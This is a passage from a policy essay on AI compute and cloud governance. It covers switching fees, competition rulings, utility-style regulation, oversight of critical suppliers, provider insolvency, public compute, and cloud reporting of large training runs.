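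From 12 January 2027, providers will generally not be able to charge for switching, but they can still charge a proportionate penalty for ending a contract early, which may matter far more. If an agency has €3 million left to pay on a contract, the ban might save it €50,000 in data charges, while a 30 percent penalty would cost €900,000. OVHcloud, a French rival of the American companies, points out in TechRadar's *The EU is banning cloud switching fees* that customers also get stuck because of proprietary formats and staff who know only one system.

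The Act has exceptions that could affect safety services. The full switching right does not cover services whose main features the provider built for one customer, or services supplied for a limited testing period. A secure site built to a government's specification could therefore be excluded, although it is one of the hardest services to replace. The Act also protects providers' trade secrets, so an agency may be unable to take away a model it has fine-tuned if the file would reveal the developer's weights. Agencies should negotiate these rights themselves rather than rely on the Act.

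The rules may also change. In October 2026, EU member states agreed their position on a package to simplify data law, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the package is not yet law.

Britain has relied more on persuasion. An inquiry by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recommended that its board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the CMA impose binding rules on them. The inquiry calculated that prices 5 percent too high would cost British customers about £500 million a year.

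In March 2026 the board chose voluntary commitments instead. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) reports that both companies agreed to stop charging British customers for moving their data when they leave. They also promised to lower the charges for using several clouds at once and to connect their data centres directly to their rivals' data centres. The EU's coming ban probably made these promises easier to make.

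The CMA said that by October the companies had abolished the leaving charges and begun connecting their data centres to Google's. It still wanted them to make it easier to manage staff logins and run the same software across clouds. On 19 November it asked developers for evidence on both problems, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

Mark Boost, who runs Civo, a smaller British cloud company, told ITPro that voluntary arrangements would have no real impact (*Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*). He competes with Microsoft and Amazon, but customers do have less protection when a provider can withdraw its promise. The CMA may still open a full cloud investigation and plans another update in spring 2027.

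The CMA has gone further on Microsoft's business software. Its inquiry found that Microsoft sometimes charged Amazon and Google more for this software than it charged customers of its own cloud. In October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. In *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026), Macfarlanes expects a final decision by 13 February 2027 and explains that the designation would also let the CMA act on the software's use in rival clouds. Microsoft disputes the finding and says its products work with competitors' services.

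The EU may soon impose binding duties on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. In June 2026 the European Commission provisionally decided to treat them as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, although they fell short of the law's numerical thresholds. The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* reports that the Commission called the companies' AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud. At the end of November, a final decision was still a few weeks away. If the Commission confirms the designation, the companies would have six months to comply.

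Governments can also use their own purchases to support competition. Tech Policy Press reports that smaller cloud providers told the CMA that public procurement was a barrier to them, and that some said public bodies had not put contracts out to fair competition. A ministry that always buys from the largest company helps create the dominance that another part of government is trying to reduce.

### Should cloud companies have the duties of a utility?

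The right to switch providers is of little use if every alternative belongs to a competitor. Narechania and Sitaraman propose borrowing stronger rules from the regulation of railways, telephone networks and electricity grids.

An **equal access** rule would require a cloud company to rent chips to rival AI developers on the same terms as its own developers get. In 1996, American regulators imposed a similar rule on electricity companies, ordering them to carry rivals' power over their transmission lines on equal terms. The rule is harder to apply to AI because Google does not pay itself a market rent, and two clusters may differ in their networks and delivery dates. Regulators could enforce it more easily for standard software, where they can compare what Microsoft charges its rivals with what it charges its own customers. If the Commission names Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as gatekeepers,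 existing limits on gatekeepers favouring their own services will impose a mild form of equal access.

An equal-access law would need a safety exception, or a cloud company might have to keep serving someone it suspected of planning an attack. A regulator would have to check refusals, since a company could use the exception to shut out a competitor. A duty on developers to serve every lawful customer for every lawful purpose would go further, and would have forced Anthropic to drop the two bans that led to its dispute with the Pentagon.

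**Price rules.** Regulators often let a utility charge enough to cover its costs and earn a set return on its investment. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that this can encourage a company to invest too much. If capital costs 8 percent a year and the regulator allows a 10 percent return, every extra $1 billion of chips adds $20 million to annual profit, whether or not customers need the chips. A fixed price cap avoids this problem, but a cap set in October 2025, when H100 rental prices were at their low, would have made the 2026 shortage worse.

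Goldstein and Salib think price and quality rules would be a disaster for AI models. Even leading experts disagree about how to improve the models, so many companies need to try different ideas, and a regulator could not know in advance which ones to approve. This objection is weaker for standard chip rental, where the product is easier to define.

**Separation.** A law could stop cloud companies from developing models, or make them keep the two businesses apart. Britain took the milder approach with BT, whose competitors also need its network. Since 2005 BT has run the network through Openreach, first a separate division and later a separate company that BT still owns. Similar rules could prevent a cloud company's model team from learning when a rival trains or an evaluator tests. Breaking up the companies would be riskier. Google designs chips for its own models, and Goldstein and Salib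 count those chips as a challenge to Nvidia's near-monopoly, so a break-up might protect Nvidia.

### Supervising suppliers that many banks share

Banks can each choose a sensible cloud provider and still leave the banking system exposed to one provider's failure, because so many choose the same one. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted services around the world, including those of Lloyds and Halifax in Britain.

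The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, gives financial regulators powers over such suppliers. In November 2025 they named 19 critical ones, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A lead regulator can demand records, inspect premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation can face daily penalties of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide revenue for up to six months. For a company with annual revenue of $365 billion, that would be up to $10 million a day.

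Regulators cannot directly force a supplier to follow their recommendations, but as a last resort they can tell banks to stop using it. The supplier may doubt this threat if the banks have no replacement. FedRAMP had a similar problem with GCC High, which it could not realistically reject.

Britain's regime also began in January 2025. The Treasury chooses the critical suppliers, which must then report serious incidents and test how they would cope with severe disruptions. They may not advertise their selection as an endorsement, because customers might then favour them. A year after the rules took effect, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not yet named any company.

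An AI version could cover the firms that host dangerous models and those that monitor for misuse. It should choose firms by what would happen if they failed, since a small firm that monitors several developers may matter more than a large one that sells office software. It would also need stricter security standards, because bank regulators worry mainly about interruptions, while the greater risk with a dangerous model is theft.

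### What if the provider goes bankrupt?

When a government calls a company critical, the company and its lenders may expect a rescue. If they do, they will take more risks. The government can reduce this problem by preparing to keep the service running while letting the company's owners lose their money.

Ordinary bankruptcy rules can fail to protect a provider's customers. When the British IT company 2e2 collapsed in 2013, its administrators asked data-centre customers for nearly £1 million to keep the machines running and warned that moving the data could take up to 16 weeks. The EU's banking rules now require contracts to provide for the return of data after a supplier's insolvency, but customers cannot get their data back if nobody is paying the supplier's staff or electricity bill.

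In the United States, a bankrupt provider can usually abandon a service contract and leave the customer to claim damages alongside other creditors. But a customer that has licensed intellectual property can generally keep using what it already has, though it cannot demand updates. An agency that holds its own licensed copy of a model is therefore much better protected against a provider's bankruptcy than one that reaches the model over the internet.

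Energy supply has a better arrangement. When the British supplier Bulb failed in 2021, a court appointed special administrators to keep supplying its 1.5 million customers. The government lent the money for this until another company, Octopus, took over a year later. A company that hosts safety-critical AI services could be required to set aside money in advance to keep them running if it fails. If the essential services cost £3 million a month to run and finding a new operator takes five months, the company would need a £15 million reserve or a bank guarantee for that amount.

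When a provider becomes insolvent, administrators normally try to get the best price for its assets, but the highest bidder for a dangerous model's weights may not be a safe owner. Security staff may also leave before the sale. The law should let a regulator block unsuitable buyers, and the reserve should pay for guards and security staff until the weights are transferred or deleted.

### How independent is publicly owned compute?

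Narechania and Sitaraman also recommend public computing, which they think would increase competition and guarantee some access for everyone. Goldstein and Salib doubt that government money would add much to an industry that already attracts enormous private investment. Three existing programmes suggest that public computing can be useful, though all three still rely on private suppliers.

| | What is public | What private companies supply | Status |
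|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Research Resource | Two supercomputers at universities | Chips and machines, with rented capacity planned | Running |
| US National AI Research Resource | Coordination and some federal supercomputers | Chips, cloud credits and software | A pilot since January 2024, with a permanent operations centre planned |
| CalCompute, California | A plan for a state-backed cluster | Not yet decided | Report due by 1 January 2027 |

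Britain owns the most of the three. Isambard-AI, built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, while Dawn uses Intel chips and Dell servers. No outside owner can rent these machines to a higher bidder, but the government still needs private companies for parts, software and the next generation of chips.

The American programme depends more on donations. When the National Science Foundation launched it, Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and other technology, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years. In 2025 the foundation invited bids to run a permanent operations centre, offering up to $35 million over five years. That money would pay for coordination rather than a large stock of chips.

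California's 2025 AI safety law provides for a group of experts to plan CalCompute, a cloud platform that the public would fully own and host, preferably at the University of California. This part of the law takes effect only if the legislature provides money, though the university may also accept private donations.

Public clusters are too small to compete with the leading developers. Isambard-AI has about 1 percent of the computing power that Anthropic agreed to rent from SpaceX. A training run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the threshold for California's rules on the largest models, would occupy the whole machine for nearly a year and a half, assuming the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed.

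Safety testing usually needs far less compute. A public cluster lets evaluators work where the developer being tested cannot watch them, and its staff learn enough about computing to recognise a bad offer from a private supplier. These are better reasons to build a public cluster than the hope of lowering market prices.

### Cloud companies as a safety checkpoint

Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips, which are easier to notice than software. In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies identify their largest customers, much as banks must, and tell the government about very large training runs. Later work by Heim and others added that cloud companies could keep records, check customers' claims about what they were doing, and cut off those who broke the law.

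A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million hours on one H100 chip at 40 percent of its top speed, or a little over three months on 30,000 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, it would cost about $210 million, so few customers would reach the limit.

The United States came close to adopting such a system. A 2021 presidential order required the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, and a 2023 order added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. The department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump took office a year later and revoked the 2023 order, leaving the 2021 order in force. In May 2025 the department advised cloud companies to look for warning signs that customers were training models for the Chinese military, because some of these services might need an export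 licence.

In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing to train the largest models, and to be able to shut those models down. The EU's AI Act puts the main duty on developers, who must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model reaches 10²⁵ operations, or once they know that it will. A developer that wants to hide will not send the notice, so a report from its cloud provider would be a useful check.

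Privacy is one objection to requiring cloud providers to report on their customers. A customer's computing records can reveal when it is developing a new product, and the provider may be a competitor. Foreign customers might move elsewhere to avoid American surveillance. The law can limit the harm by requiring providers to report only the customer's identity, its total use and whether the work looks like training. The provider would not need to read prompts or inspect the model, and it should keep the reports from its own model developers.

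Evasion is the harder problem, because a customer can use shell companies, buy through a reseller or rent chips in another country. It can also divide the work among providers, although this slows training. If each provider reports only customers who reach 10²⁶ operations, a customer can avoid a report by using two providers. Lowering the limit to 10²⁵ would force the customer to use more than ten, and would still affect only customers who spend about $21 million or more. A government office could then add up the reports from different providers, which no provider can do alone.

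Companies that own their chips have no cloud provider to report them. Google and SpaceX could train very large models without renting compute, so chip owners need the same reporting duties as cloud companies.

Any fixed compute limit will also become outdated. If better methods keep halving the compute needed to train a model every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ in three years, less than half the EU's limit. Governments can learn about the newest dangers from reports on large training runs, but those reports won't stop others from reproducing the same abilities cheaply a few years later. This trend is Goldstein and Salib's best evidence against monopoly, but it also makes AI harder to control by regulating compute.

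### When competition and safety conflict

Having more providers gives buyers more choice, but it also gives regulators more companies to inspect. A regulator with 50 inspectors can send ten to each of five providers, but only one to each of 50. Some of the new providers will also be less careful than the existing ones, and an attacker needs to find only one of these less careful companies.

Safety rules can weaken competition. If identity checks, security and reporting cost every provider £5 million a year, that is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that earns £10 billion, but 5 percent for one that earns £100 million. Exempting small providers would protect competition, but evaders could then use those providers. Basing the duty on the size of the customer's order would be better. A small company that rents out a few hundred chips at a time would have little to report, while one that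 took a $21 million order could afford the paperwork.

Fierce competition can also leave less money for safety. Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which four AI companies each earn $10 trillion a year in revenue but keep only 1 percent as profit. If one of them voluntarily spent 2 percent of its revenue on extra safety work, it would make a loss. The companies might agree to all do the work or to delay a risky model, but competition authorities could treat such an agreement as a cartel. A law that applied to all four would avoid both problems.

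Governments can choose different numbers of providers for different services. They can encourage many companies to sell ordinary computing and routine use of AI models, where mistakes do limited harm and buyers benefit most from low prices. For models whose theft could cause a catastrophe, they may have to approve only a few hosts and accept higher prices. Those hosts would be hard to replace, so they most need inspections and a plan for what happens if they go bankrupt.
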